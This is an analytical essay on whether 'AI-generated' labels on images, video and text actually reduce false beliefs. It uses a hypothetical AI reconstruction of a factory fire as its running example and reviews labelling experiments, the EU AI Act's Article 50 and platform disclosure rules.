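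On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the false headlines was 4.35 without tips, 3.84 with general advice and 3.62 with the tips about AI images. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The tips about AI images did make people slightly better at telling real headlines from false ones. The median gap between a person's belief in the two was 0.70 points with these tips, 0.60 with general advice and 0.50 with none. The benefit may not last, because AI images contain fewer and fewer of the flaws the tips describe.

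The tips in this study were "specific" in another sense: they were about AI images, but they did not identify any image as fake or any detail as invented. Guo and colleagues expected them to work better than general advice partly because, in eyewitness research, warnings that identified the misleading details worked better than warnings that did not. The parallel is loose, because the tips left people to find the fakes themselves.

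### Explaining a video and marking its parts

More detail helps only if people read it. For *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed real and computer-generated robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Half of the participants saw captions that identified each video as real or computer-generated and described what the robot was doing or what gave the fake away. For example, one caption explained that the robot's feet "levitate as it moves backwards".

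Without captions, people correctly classified 62.0% of the videos as real or computer-generated. Captions raised this by 4.7 percentage points, eliminating about one in eight errors. That is a small improvement, given that every caption gave the correct answer and people were asked to read them. Some people may have ignored the captions, and others may have trusted their own impression of the video more.

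The captions also said whether a person was controlling a real robot remotely, which improved answers to that question by 2.9 points. The captions had even less effect on what people believed the robots could do. Correct answers rose by 1.5 points on where a robot could perform its task and by 1.2 points on the range of tasks it could manage. When people later watched videos without captions, they were still slightly better at recognising computer-generated ones, but the effect on their beliefs about the robots' abilities was no longer detectable.

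Nakajima compared detailed captions with no captions at all, so the results cannot show whether explaining the levitating feet helped more than the words "computer-generated" would have. The captions also explained visible flaws, and an invented fire door may have none.

In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested labels with basic, moderate and maximum detail on AI-generated images. They studied how users perceive the images, not whether users believe an invented element.

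Another approach is to mark the parts of a picture that AI has changed. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that a generic "AI-generated" label doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an image made from scratch. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experimental social media feed that shows this difference. The person who posts an image outlines the altered regions and explains what AI did there and why. Viewers can blur those regions and read the explanation on top of them.

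Fifteen viewers tried the feed on nine posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Twelve said they understood how AI had been used, and fourteen said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. These answers are encouraging, but the sample was small, and the study did not test whether anyone stopped believing the altered details.

In LeeYouk, the fifteen people who created posts had trouble describing the changes accurately. When they were given an entirely AI-generated picture of an airstrike, six outlined nearly all of it, three outlined part of it and six outlined nothing. One person selected "audio cleanup" for all three still images. A professional film-maker would presumably do better than a volunteer trying an unfamiliar tool, but someone would still need to check the labels.

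Marking the AI-generated regions suits a real photograph with a few additions. It doesn't help with the Eastmere video because AI generated every part of every frame, so outlining those regions would amount to an item-level label.

The makers of a reconstruction may not know every invented detail in it. Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, asked 20 people to edit images with an AI tool that recorded how each region had changed. The participants credited themselves with directing the changes and the AI with determining the visual details. Looking at the record afterwards helped them remember what they had done. Similarly, a director who asks for a smoky corridor might get a propped-open door without deciding to include one. A record of the instructions would show that the software added the door, making it easier to write an accurate label.

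### Three labels for the factory fire

The following labels would all be truthful, but they would leave the viewer with very different amounts of work.

| Type | Wording | Closest evidence | Likely effect on belief in the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "This video is AI-generated." | Reduced belief in misleading images by 0.14 to 0.23 standard deviations (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Small |
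| Item-level harm | "This AI-generated video could mislead you about the fire." | Reduced belief in misleading images by 0.34 standard deviations (Wittenberg and colleagues) | Somewhat larger, at least at first |
| Detail-level | "The fire, its date and the eleven injuries are documented. We invented the foreman's words, the propped-open door and the worker who runs back inside. Nobody knows whether the door was open." | History-film warnings that described and corrected an error | Largest, if viewers read it |

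The process label is the weakest because it gives the viewer no reason to doubt the film-makers' research. Another reason to expect little from it is that an AI label made almost no difference in the experiment on policy messages. The harm label gives her a reason for doubt but doesn't tell her what to doubt, and it may also make her doubt the date and the injuries. The general warning about history films was also unspecific, and it had little or no effect a week later.

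Of the three labels, only the detail-level one tells her to discount the door but trust the date. The evidence for it is indirect, because the history-film warnings gave viewers the correct fact, while the Eastmere label can only say that nobody knows it. Apparently, nobody has tested such a label on an AI reconstruction.

Its main disadvantage is its length. The label has 32 words, so at three words a second it would take about eleven seconds to read, almost a fifth of a one-minute video. If only 40% of viewers read it and it removed 80% of the video's influence on them, it would remove 32% of the influence overall. A harm label that removed only 40% of the influence on its readers would do equally well if 80% of viewers read it. A detail-level label in small type could therefore easily do worse than a short, prominent warning.

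The makers could avoid much of this problem by splitting the label. The words "AI reconstruction" could stay on screen throughout, "No record that this door was open" could appear with the door, and the complete list could fill the screen at the end. If there are too many inventions to list, those that assign blame, such as the foreman's order and the door, should come before details like the pattern on a worker's shirt.

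Film-makers may have a commercial reason to prefer less detailed labels. LeeYouk describes research in which detailed disclosures about AI in news articles led readers to check sources more often but reduced their trust and subscriptions, even though they had said they wanted detail. A publisher that judged labels by subscriptions alone might therefore drop the detailed labels that led readers to check sources.

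### Making invented scenes look invented

A film-maker could instead draw the invented scenes as animation, tint them or give them an obviously artificial texture. Viewers can't overlook a style that fills the screen, and it remains when someone crops out a caption or shares an extract. Viewers may also remember the style longer than a label. Someone who remembers a door as a charcoal drawing has a clue to where she saw it, even if she has forgotten the label.

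No published experiment seems to have tested whether a stylised look makes people less likely to believe the invented details of AI reconstructions. A test would need to show people the same invented details in photorealistic and stylised versions, then compare their belief in those details with that of people who saw neither.

The closest evidence is mixed. People pick up fewer errors from fantasy and science fiction than from stories in familiar settings, which suggests that a setting far from the real world offers some protection. But in Nash's experiments with doctored photographs, even fakes that were clumsily edited or carried a notice kept most of their influence. Students also learned errors from Hollywood films, although these are visibly staged.

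Stylising a whole scene also fails to show which parts are invented. A charcoal drawing of the corridor would show the documented calendar and the invented door in the same style, and viewers might reasonably assume the artist worked from the inspector's report. Varying the style within the picture would help more, with documented objects in full colour and invented ones in outline, but viewers would first have to learn what each style means.

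Stylisation can also leave out the unknown detail. In LeeYouk's feed, a viewer who leaves the blur on never sees what AI put in the blurred regions. The Eastmere video could use smoke to hide the fire door and machine noise to drown out the foreman. It would be less dramatic, but it would no longer include a propped-open door or an order that nobody recorded.

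## Does a label also make viewers doubt what is true?

An "AI-generated" label on the Eastmere video applies to the documented date of the fire as well as the invented propped-open door. A viewer who takes the label seriously may doubt the door, but also the facts about when and where the fire happened and how many people it injured.

Her doubt would be reasonable, because the label gives her no reason to trust the date more than the door. If she thinks the makers invented about half of what she sees, and she knows nothing else about the fire, the best she can do is treat each detail as about equally likely to be true or invented.

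If researchers calculate residual influence (R) only for false details, it doesn't measure whether a label also makes viewers doubt true ones. A label that made viewers disbelieve the whole video would have an R of 0, the ideal score.

### True claims with AI-generated pictures

Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), later presented as *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They had 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union judge 24 social media posts, each combining a picture with a claim. Half the pictures were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-generated" on every AI picture. A third group saw the same label with deliberate errors, missing from a third of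 the AI pictures and present on a third of the human-made ones.

The main comparisons combine the two groups that saw labels. Those groups rejected 84.9% of the false claims with AI pictures, compared with 82.1% in the group without labels. But they also believed fewer of the true claims with AI pictures. Belief in all true claims fell from 43% to 41%, and belief in those with human-made pictures barely changed, so the drop for those with AI pictures must have been around four percentage points. Rounding makes that figure imprecise, but the labels seem to have reduced belief in true claims at least roughly as much as in false ones.

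The participants were unusually suspicious because the researchers had asked them to identify false claims. Even without labels, they believed fewer than half of the true claims. The researchers also found too few true posts with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Some of those pictures may have looked dubious with the new captions.

A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, had a similar result. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI images in political news posts lowered belief in the posts even when their claims were true. However, *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found that labels on political images changed people's beliefs about the images' origin but not about whether the content was true.

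### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Labels can also lower belief in true text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 16 news headlines to almost 2,000 Americans. The AI label lowered participants' ratings of the headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for the label "False". The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, regardless of whether a person or ChatGPT had written them.

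A second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, tested what readers took the label to mean. Some read that AI had polished the style of a journalist's article, and others that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no significant effect with either explanation. When readers learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered their ratings about as much as it did with no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume "AI-generated" means AI did all the work.

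For the Eastmere video, this suggests adding a note that researchers wrote the script and AI only produced the pictures. The note might well preserve viewers' belief in the date and the injuries. But it would probably also preserve their belief in the door, because it lends credibility to the whole script.

### A label that made false posts more credible

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social media site Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, appeared below a red notice stating that a check had detected AI-generated content.

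On a five-point scale, the notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by about 0.71. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. With it, they rated the false posts slightly more credible, but the difference could be due to chance.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, so the notice made pseudo-scientific claims seem more factual. They attribute the lower ratings for accurate posts to a different stereotype, that AI is cold and therefore bad at explaining things. This accounts for both changes but seems strained. A simpler possibility is that the notice confused people and pushed their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people rated highly in a pilot study and false posts that people rated poorly, so ratings for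 the accurate posts had room to fall and those for the false posts had room to rise.

The result also comes from only four false posts, and the increase was much larger for those about food than for those about disease. No other study in this section found that putting an AI label on false claims made them more believable. Treating the increase as the usual effect of a label would be a mistake, at least until someone repeats the experiment with many more posts.

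### What a missing label implies

Labels can also change belief in material that doesn't carry one. Suppose fact-checkers label some of the false headlines on a website. A reader who sees a headline without a label may infer that they checked it and found it to be true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, used Bayes' rule to show that this inference can be rational. In a simplified version of their model, in which fact-checkers never make mistakes:

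P(true, given no label) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

Here p is how likely the reader thinks a headline is to be true before considering labels, and c is the share of false headlines that the fact-checkers catch. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.75, a headline without a label has a 0.8 chance of being true.

In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines. Some participants saw a warning on half of the false headlines that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of those headlines by 0.032. It also raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a warning by 0.011, whether they were true or false.

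The second experiment used a much more conspicuous stamp, the word "FALSE" in red, on 12 of 16 false headlines. The 1,568 participants, who all sometimes share political news, were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none were stamped. When some were stamped, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

Trusting the unstamped headlines more was sensible because 16 of the 20 were true, but it also meant trusting the four false ones more. Overall, the stamps reduced willingness to share false headlines to about 21%, so they did more good than harm. When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the implied truth effect reversed slightly, presumably because a missing stamp now meant that nobody had checked the headline.

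An AI label could make unlabelled pictures look like genuine photographs, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested this on 877 German Instagram users in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Each user saw twelve posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and judged whether the event shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

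On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by 0.091 and 0.093 respectively. Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. That increase was statistically significant for authentic photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011), although the study was too small to show that the two differed. If the increase is mainly for authentic photographs, it is an advantage of labelling, because people believe more in events that happened.

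But authentic photographs can also accompany false claims, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels elsewhere in the feed made people more likely to believe those claims. Overall, people believed 28% of false claims whether or not the feed had labels, so the labels apparently shifted belief from false claims with AI pictures to false claims with human-made ones. The researchers suggest that people took a missing label as a sign of truth, or were so focused on spotting AI that they forgot about older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context.

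Other studies have found mixed evidence of these spillovers. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment. But the confidence interval in their second experiment reaches 0.11 on a six-point scale (0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1), so it does not rule out an effect as large as the one in Germany.

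Sanderson and colleagues also found almost no overall effect. Their explanation is that seeing labelled images made people infer that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made them more sceptical in general, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. If so, a set of labels could increase or reduce belief in unlabelled images, depending on which reaction it provokes more strongly.

Documentaries have the same problem when only some shots carry a label. If "AI" appears on the scene in the corridor but not on a scene staged with actors, viewers may mistake the staged scene for archive footage. *Ghost in the Machine* avoids this by marking the remaining shots "NOT AI", much as the "TRUE" stamps removed the ambiguity for headlines.

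A detail-level label could create an implied truth effect within a single scene. Suppose the makers of the Eastmere video also invented a locked window but forgot to list it. A viewer who reads that they invented the door, the foreman's words and the worker's return may conclude that the window is documented, and believe in it more firmly than if the label had said only "AI-generated". Listing the documented facts as well should help, because the window would then appear on neither list.

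### Doubting genuine video

General warnings can make people doubt genuine recordings. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) showed some videos below a warning that computers can now convincingly make people "appear to say things they've never said". The warning did not say that the video itself was fake.

In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched a fictional politician propose requiring doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Some saw the original recording and others saw a deepfake version. The warning increased suspicion that the video was a deepfake by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale among those who saw the deepfake, and by 0.73 points among those who saw the original. These effects did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the warning helped people tell the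 deepfake from the original.

The second experiment used a real clip from 2002, in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that he was a Republican, so the promise would have surprised many of them. With the warning, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% without it. The warning also reduced the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion, by 14.1 percentage points.

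Ternovski and colleagues interpret their results as showing that such warnings erode trust in political video. But the warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers may reasonably have taken it as a sign that the clip was suspect and doubted only that clip. Altay and Gilardi measured trust in news and journalists directly and found that AI labels on headlines did not reduce it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), based on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, found that a label on an article made it seem less accurate but did not increase people's general concern about misinformation. These studies showed people labels only briefly, so they can't rule out a gradual loss of trust over years of exposure.

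For a documentary that mixes AI scenes with real footage of the burnt-out factory, doubt about individual clips is the more immediate problem. An opening notice that "some scenes are AI-generated" could lead viewers to reject the real footage. Participants in one of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups worried that wrongly labelled historic photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

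### Why do the results conflict?

The findings differ partly because researchers asked different questions. Sanderson and colleagues asked both whether a person had made the picture and whether the claim was true, and found that labels affected only the answers about who made it. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event in the picture took place. For a fabricated picture of a boxer holding a flag in the ring, that is nearly the same as asking whether the picture is real.

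A label's effect also depends on whether the picture is the evidence for the claim. If a photograph is the only evidence that a politician fought the police, a label removes that evidence, but a label on a picture that merely illustrates a caption should make little difference to whether the caption is true. A label on text is different because it describes the author. Gallegos and colleagues described their AI author as an "expert" and found no change in how accurate people thought its policy messages were, while Altay and Gilardi's readers assumed that nobody had supervised the AI.

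Spillovers can appear only when people see labelled and unlabelled items together. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single misleading post, so they could not have detected whether labels made people believe true posts less or unlabelled posts more. Many of these effects are only a few percentage points, so some studies will miss them by chance.

The documented facts in a reconstruction are probably most like true captions shown with AI pictures, because viewers rely on the film-makers' research more than on the images. That suggests an "AI-generated" label would reduce belief in those facts by only a few points. Caution about one detail also doesn't necessarily make viewers doubt the rest, as the minibus experiment showed. But the history of the fire is new to most viewers, and they have little other information to rely on if they start to doubt the film.

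### Measuring discernment

A study of labels should measure discernment, the gap between belief in true details and belief in invented ones:

D = T − F

T is average belief in the documented details and F is average belief in the inventions. In this made-up example, viewers of the Eastmere video rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each detail is to be true. The figures for the inventions are the same as in the earlier example about the door.

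| What people saw | Documented details (T) | Inventions (F) | Discernment (D) | R for the inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Video without a label | 75 | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| Video with "AI-generated" | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Video with a detail-level label | 75 | 30 | 45 | 0.2 |

The "AI-generated" label halves the influence of the invented details, which is a fairly good result judged by R alone, but it also halves what viewers learn from the video about the real fire. Viewers who see this label are no better at separating fact from invention than people who never saw the video. The detail-level label removes more of the false belief and leaves the true belief intact.

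Researchers should report T and F as well as D. A label that reduced belief in the inventions to 0 and in the documented details to 45 would also have a D of 45, but its viewers would know much less about the fire.

When people answer only "true" or "false", researchers often use a related measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, can be measured as d′ = z(H) − z(FA). H is the share of true claims a person believes, FA is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell true from false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found an average d′ across participants of 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Discernment was therefore slightly lower with labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p =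 0.046). Altay and Gilardi's label left discernment roughly unchanged, because it lowered belief in true and false headlines by similar amounts. In Lin and Zhang's experiment, discernment disappeared with labels.

All of these labels described how the material was made but didn't identify what was false. A test of a detail-level label would need documented details that are as plausible as the invented ones. Otherwise, D would partly measure plausibility. Researchers could arrange this by using a fictional fire and varying the record. For half the participants, the inspector's report would document the propped-open door, and the locked window would be the video makers' invention. For the other half, the report would document the locked window, and the propped-open door would be invented.

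## Do the labels that laws and platforms require match the designs that work?

If the makers released the Eastmere video in December 2026, most of the rules that might apply would require them to disclose that AI produced it, but none would require them to disclose that they invented the propped-open door. Lawmakers and platforms have mostly settled on labels that cover a whole item and describe how it was made, and have worked harder on making those labels visible than on making them informative.

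### The European Union's duty to disclose deepfakes

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its fourth paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires those who use AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content "has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act defines a deepfake broadly, as any AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful".

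The Eastmere video almost certainly fits this definition. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a person or event counts as "existing" if it could plausibly have existed, so the invented foreman qualifies. The definition applies whether or not the makers meant to deceive anyone. The guidelines list untruthful representations in documentaries as an example of AI use that is likely to mislead an audience.

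They also distinguish authenticity (where content came from) from truthfulness (whether its facts are correct). A video can therefore count as a deepfake partly because it gets facts wrong, yet its makers only have to disclose that AI was involved. The invented door helps bring the Eastmere video under the law, but the label doesn't have to mention the door.

The duty applies only to professional use. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that someone who shares a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity is exempt, unless they regularly make money from it. Film-makers also don't have to label deepfakes they generated before 2 August 2026, even if they release them later. That probably exempts much of the AI footage in *Be Brave*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026.

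AI companies have a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. Companies with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Viewers can't see these marks, so film-makers can't use them in place of a label. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

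### Is a documentary "evidently" artistic?

Article 50 sets a lighter duty for deepfakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". The makers must still disclose them, but in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. Whether a documentary qualifies is debatable.

The guidelines mostly support applying the standard duty. Under them, a documentary may be evidently creative in some situations, but if a work is both informative and creative, "the informative character should always prevail". They also exclude works whose nature may be unclear to the audience. The Eastmere video informs people about a real fire, and its viewers could easily be unsure how much of it is fiction.

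A film-maker seeking the lighter duty would still have a reasonable case. The guidelines count cinema among the arts and describe a creative work as one that involves creative choices, which nearly every documentary does. They deny the lighter duty to content that is "exclusively" informative, which few documentaries are, and allow it for films with digital replicas of dead people. Most importantly, the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter, and Article 50 itself does not contain the rule that the informative character prevails.

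The standard duty seems the better reading for a one-minute video that explains how a fire happened, while the lighter one is easier to defend for a personal, essay-like film at a festival. The setting could matter as much as the content, because where people see a work and what they expect from it both count under the guidelines. The same shot of the fire door might therefore fall under the lighter duty in a cinema and the standard one when the distributor posts it as a clip.

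### What the code of practice recommends

Film-makers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. The code describes an optional icon in three variants, all of which show the letters "AI". One adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and the third leaves room for the user's own text.

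The EU tested several label designs on people in a number of member states, and those with an explicit word were significantly clearer and more noticeable. This fits the advertising experiment in which an icon did worse than text. But the EU tests measured whether people noticed, understood and trusted the label, and how authentic the content seemed to them, not whether they believed what the content showed.

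The code's rules on timing fit the evidence better than its wording does. Under the standard duty, a label must appear at the start of a video, again after any interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. The code also encourages film-makers to keep the label on screen throughout. Viewers must be able to see it without clicking. These rules should help with the biggest practical problem, which is that many people never notice a label.

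The code allows much less visible labels for artistic works. A film-maker can put the label in the programme notes, on the entrance ticket or in the opening or end credits. End credits are hard to reconcile with the code's requirement that people see the label no later than the deepfake.

A notice on a ticket comes early enough, but it can't identify which scenes are AI-generated. If the Eastmere film mixed AI scenes with real footage of the burnt-out factory, the notice would be much like the general warnings that failed with history films, and it could make viewers doubt the real footage too. The lighter duty therefore allows the weakest kind of label for feature documentaries, even though these are long, absorbing and full of plausible detail.

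The code's closest equivalent to a detail-level label is an optional second layer, where film-makers can explain what AI has changed, such as a person's face. This could work well for a retouched photograph. But in the Eastmere video, AI generated both the documented date on the calendar and the invented door, so a list of what AI produced would include both without showing which was invented.

### China, India, California and New York

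Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, reports that AI labels are now mandatory for some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York. The rules differ in what else they cover and in who has to add the label.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, specify in unusual detail how visible labels must be. An AI-generated video must have a prominent label on its opening frame and around the player, and may have more in the middle or at the end. Under the accompanying national standard, the height of the text must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, and the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. At three words a second, viewers can read about six words in two seconds, but they would need about eleven seconds to read the detail-level label suggested earlier for the Eastmere video.

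Chinese platforms must also check uploads for signs of AI and label some videos as only possible or suspected AI-generated content. This is more honest than a label that implies certainty, but the doubt is about whether AI made the video. A viewer who reads "suspected AI" learns no more about the fire door than one who reads "AI-generated".

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. The rules cover synthetic material that looks real and depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for reality. The Eastmere video fits this description well. The label must be prominent, but the government dropped a draft requirement that it cover at least a tenth of the picture. Large social media companies must ask people who upload material whether it is synthetic, and label it if it is.

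California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI companies to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and sound their systems generate, and to give users the option of adding a visible one. Under this law, someone watching the Eastmere video would see a label only if the film-makers had chosen to include it. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* also covers state laws on election deepfakes, but these would not apply to a video about a factory fire.

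New York's law is narrower still. It requires only advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated figures that look human but are not recognisable as any real performer. It would not require a disclosure for the foreman in a documentary, where viewers are much more likely to take his words as history than in an advertisement.

### What platforms display

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI material that alters footage of a real event or depicts a scene that did not occur. This wording is hard to apply to reconstructions of partly documented scenes. The Eastmere fire occurred, but no record shows anyone running back into it, so the makers would have to decide whether the scene "occurred". Disclosing it would be sensible.

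YouTube used to put the label for most videos in the expanded description. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company made its labels more prominent and began automatically labelling some photorealistic AI content that creators had not disclosed. Both changes should mean more viewers see a label.

A disclosure must also be prominent under the EU guidelines. It is not clear if people have to look for it under layers of menus. Film-makers can use a platform's labelling tool to meet their duty only if the resulting label is clear enough. If it is not, the film-makers are responsible under Article 50, not a platform that merely distributes the video.

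Under rules Meta changed this month, creators must label photorealistic images and video and realistic audio that people could reasonably mistake for authentic recordings (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Instagram will stop recommending posts that break this rule and may restrict accounts that repeatedly break it. The rule is broader than before because Meta's earlier examples of what needed a label covered video and audio but excluded images.

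Instagram also promises that adding a label will not reduce a post's reach. Creators now risk having their posts recommended to fewer people if they hide their use of AI, but not if they disclose it. But Instagram accepts that its detection systems miss some AI posts. People may take an unlabelled reconstruction for real footage, especially if they are used to seeing labels on others.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook is making the same change and also introducing an "AI-generated Page" tag for accounts. An account tag is even less specific than a tag on a video. If a local history page posted both the Eastmere video and genuine photographs of the factory, the tag would cast doubt on all of them equally.

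Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains how the company measures its "AI info" label. Meta counts a view each time the label appears on a user's screen, and an action each time someone interacts with it, such as by clicking to learn more. Neither figure measures how many people read and remembered the label, or whether it changed what they believed. The experiments on news pictures and advertisements suggest that a label could get a very high number of views even if hardly anyone notices it.

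TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI images, audio and video. It displays an "AI-generated" label with the post, and adds one automatically if the file's metadata shows that AI produced it. As on the other platforms, the label describes how the material was made.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, wants the company to go further. Its decision on a video from the 2025 war, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), calls for better detection, better labelling methods and more information about where media come from. These measures would be valuable in a war, when the main question is often whether footage is real. They would help the Eastmere viewer less, because she may already know that the footage is synthetic and still not know whether the door was open.

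### Guidelines from documentary-makers

The Archival Producers Alliance's 2024 guidelines for film-makers encourage them to keep a record of the AI material they use and to make sure that audiences can tell it from authentic media. They can do this with on-screen text, a distinctive visual style, narration or credits. The guidelines are voluntary, so a director who ignores them risks only criticism from colleagues.

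The internal record could be especially useful, because logging each generated shot with its sources would soon produce a list of invented details. But the guidelines are mainly for keeping AI images separate from genuine archive material, so a film could follow them closely without mentioning the door.

Rachel Antell, the Alliance's co-founder, wants more openness about elements tied to a specific time, place or person. By her standard, a generic shot of smoke would need less disclosure than the corridor at Eastmere. This fits the evidence better than the legal tests do, because it depends on what a viewer might wrongly learn, while EU law and Instagram's rules depend more on how real the picture looks. Under the EU guidelines, an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image of a historical event is not a deepfake, and Instagram exempts clearly stylised material. A charcoal drawing of the propped-open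 door might therefore need no label, although nobody has shown that a drawing would make viewers less likely to believe the door was propped open.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Level | Wording | Timing | Separates true from invented details? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, standard duty with the code | Item | Process: "AI", usually with "generated" or "modified" | Start, after interruptions and, where possible, at intervals | No |
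| EU, lighter duty with the code | Item, but close to general for a film that mixes AI and real footage | Process | Before or during the film, or in the credits | No |
| China | Item | Process, sometimes "possible" or "suspected" | Opening frame, for at least two seconds | No |
| India | Item | Process | Prominent display | No |
| California | Item, if the user adds it | Process | Up to the user | No |
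| New York, advertisements only | Item | Process: synthetic performer | In the advertisement | No |
| YouTube | Item | Process | Alongside the video | No |
| Meta | Item, or a whole account | Process: "AI info" or "AI-generated Page" | With the post or on the account | No |
| TikTok | Item | Process: "AI-generated" | With the post | No |
| Archival Producers Alliance | Usually a shot or scene | Up to the film-maker | Up to the film-maker | Only if the film-maker chooses |

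These labels have the wrong content for preventing false beliefs. The experiments support labels that warn viewers they could be misled or, better still, name what is invented. None of the laws or platform rules in the table requires either kind for every reconstruction. But they don't stop film-makers from adding such a warning, and the third version of the EU icon leaves room for extra text.

### The case for a simple process label

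One good reason for lawmakers to prefer "AI-generated" is that a computer can add the label automatically, whereas a detail-level label requires someone who knows the subject. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that the code encourages AI companies to build a labelling function into their tools. A platform that receives huge numbers of videos could not research the history behind each one.

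A uniform label is also easier to learn than a different notice from every film-maker. Once people know what "AI" in the corner of a screen means, they can recognise it on a news clip, an advertisement or a documentary, whatever language they speak. The label is also short enough to stay on screen for the whole video, unlike a list of invented details.

Regulators would also find a rule about truth very hard to enforce. They can often tell whether AI generated a video by looking for a hidden mark or asking for production files. To enforce a detail-level rule at Eastmere, an official would have to decide what the historical record shows about a door in 1974. If former workers and the company disagreed, the government would in effect be choosing a side. A process label avoids this and does not accuse an honest film-maker of misleading anyone.

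Labels can also serve purposes other than correcting false beliefs. Some people want to know whether a dead person's voice is a recording, whether actors had any part in a scene or whether footage survives in an archive. An "AI-generated" label gives them useful information even if it doesn't change what they believe about the event. Under the EU's code, labels are explicitly meant to disclose where content came from, not how trustworthy it is. By that standard, a label could succeed even if it left residual influence at 1.

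This is a fair defence of the label as a minimum, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. The Commission's guidelines list misinformation, manipulation and deception among the risks that Article 50 is meant to reduce, so it is reasonable to ask whether the labels reduce them. Neutrality about truth also means that a carefully researched reconstruction has to carry the same label as a careless one, so the label gives no advantage to film-makers who check every detail.

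Under EU law, a publisher does not have to label an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, that review must at least include fact-checking. Video has no such exemption, and dropping the label from a fact-checked reconstruction would be a bad idea because viewers could mistake it for real footage. But the text rule shows that regulators can ask whether a publisher checked the facts without deciding for themselves what is true.

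The cost argument is also much weaker for documentaries than for social media in general. A production company with researchers and lawyers has to check its script anyway, and any shot its researchers find no source for belongs on the list of inventions.
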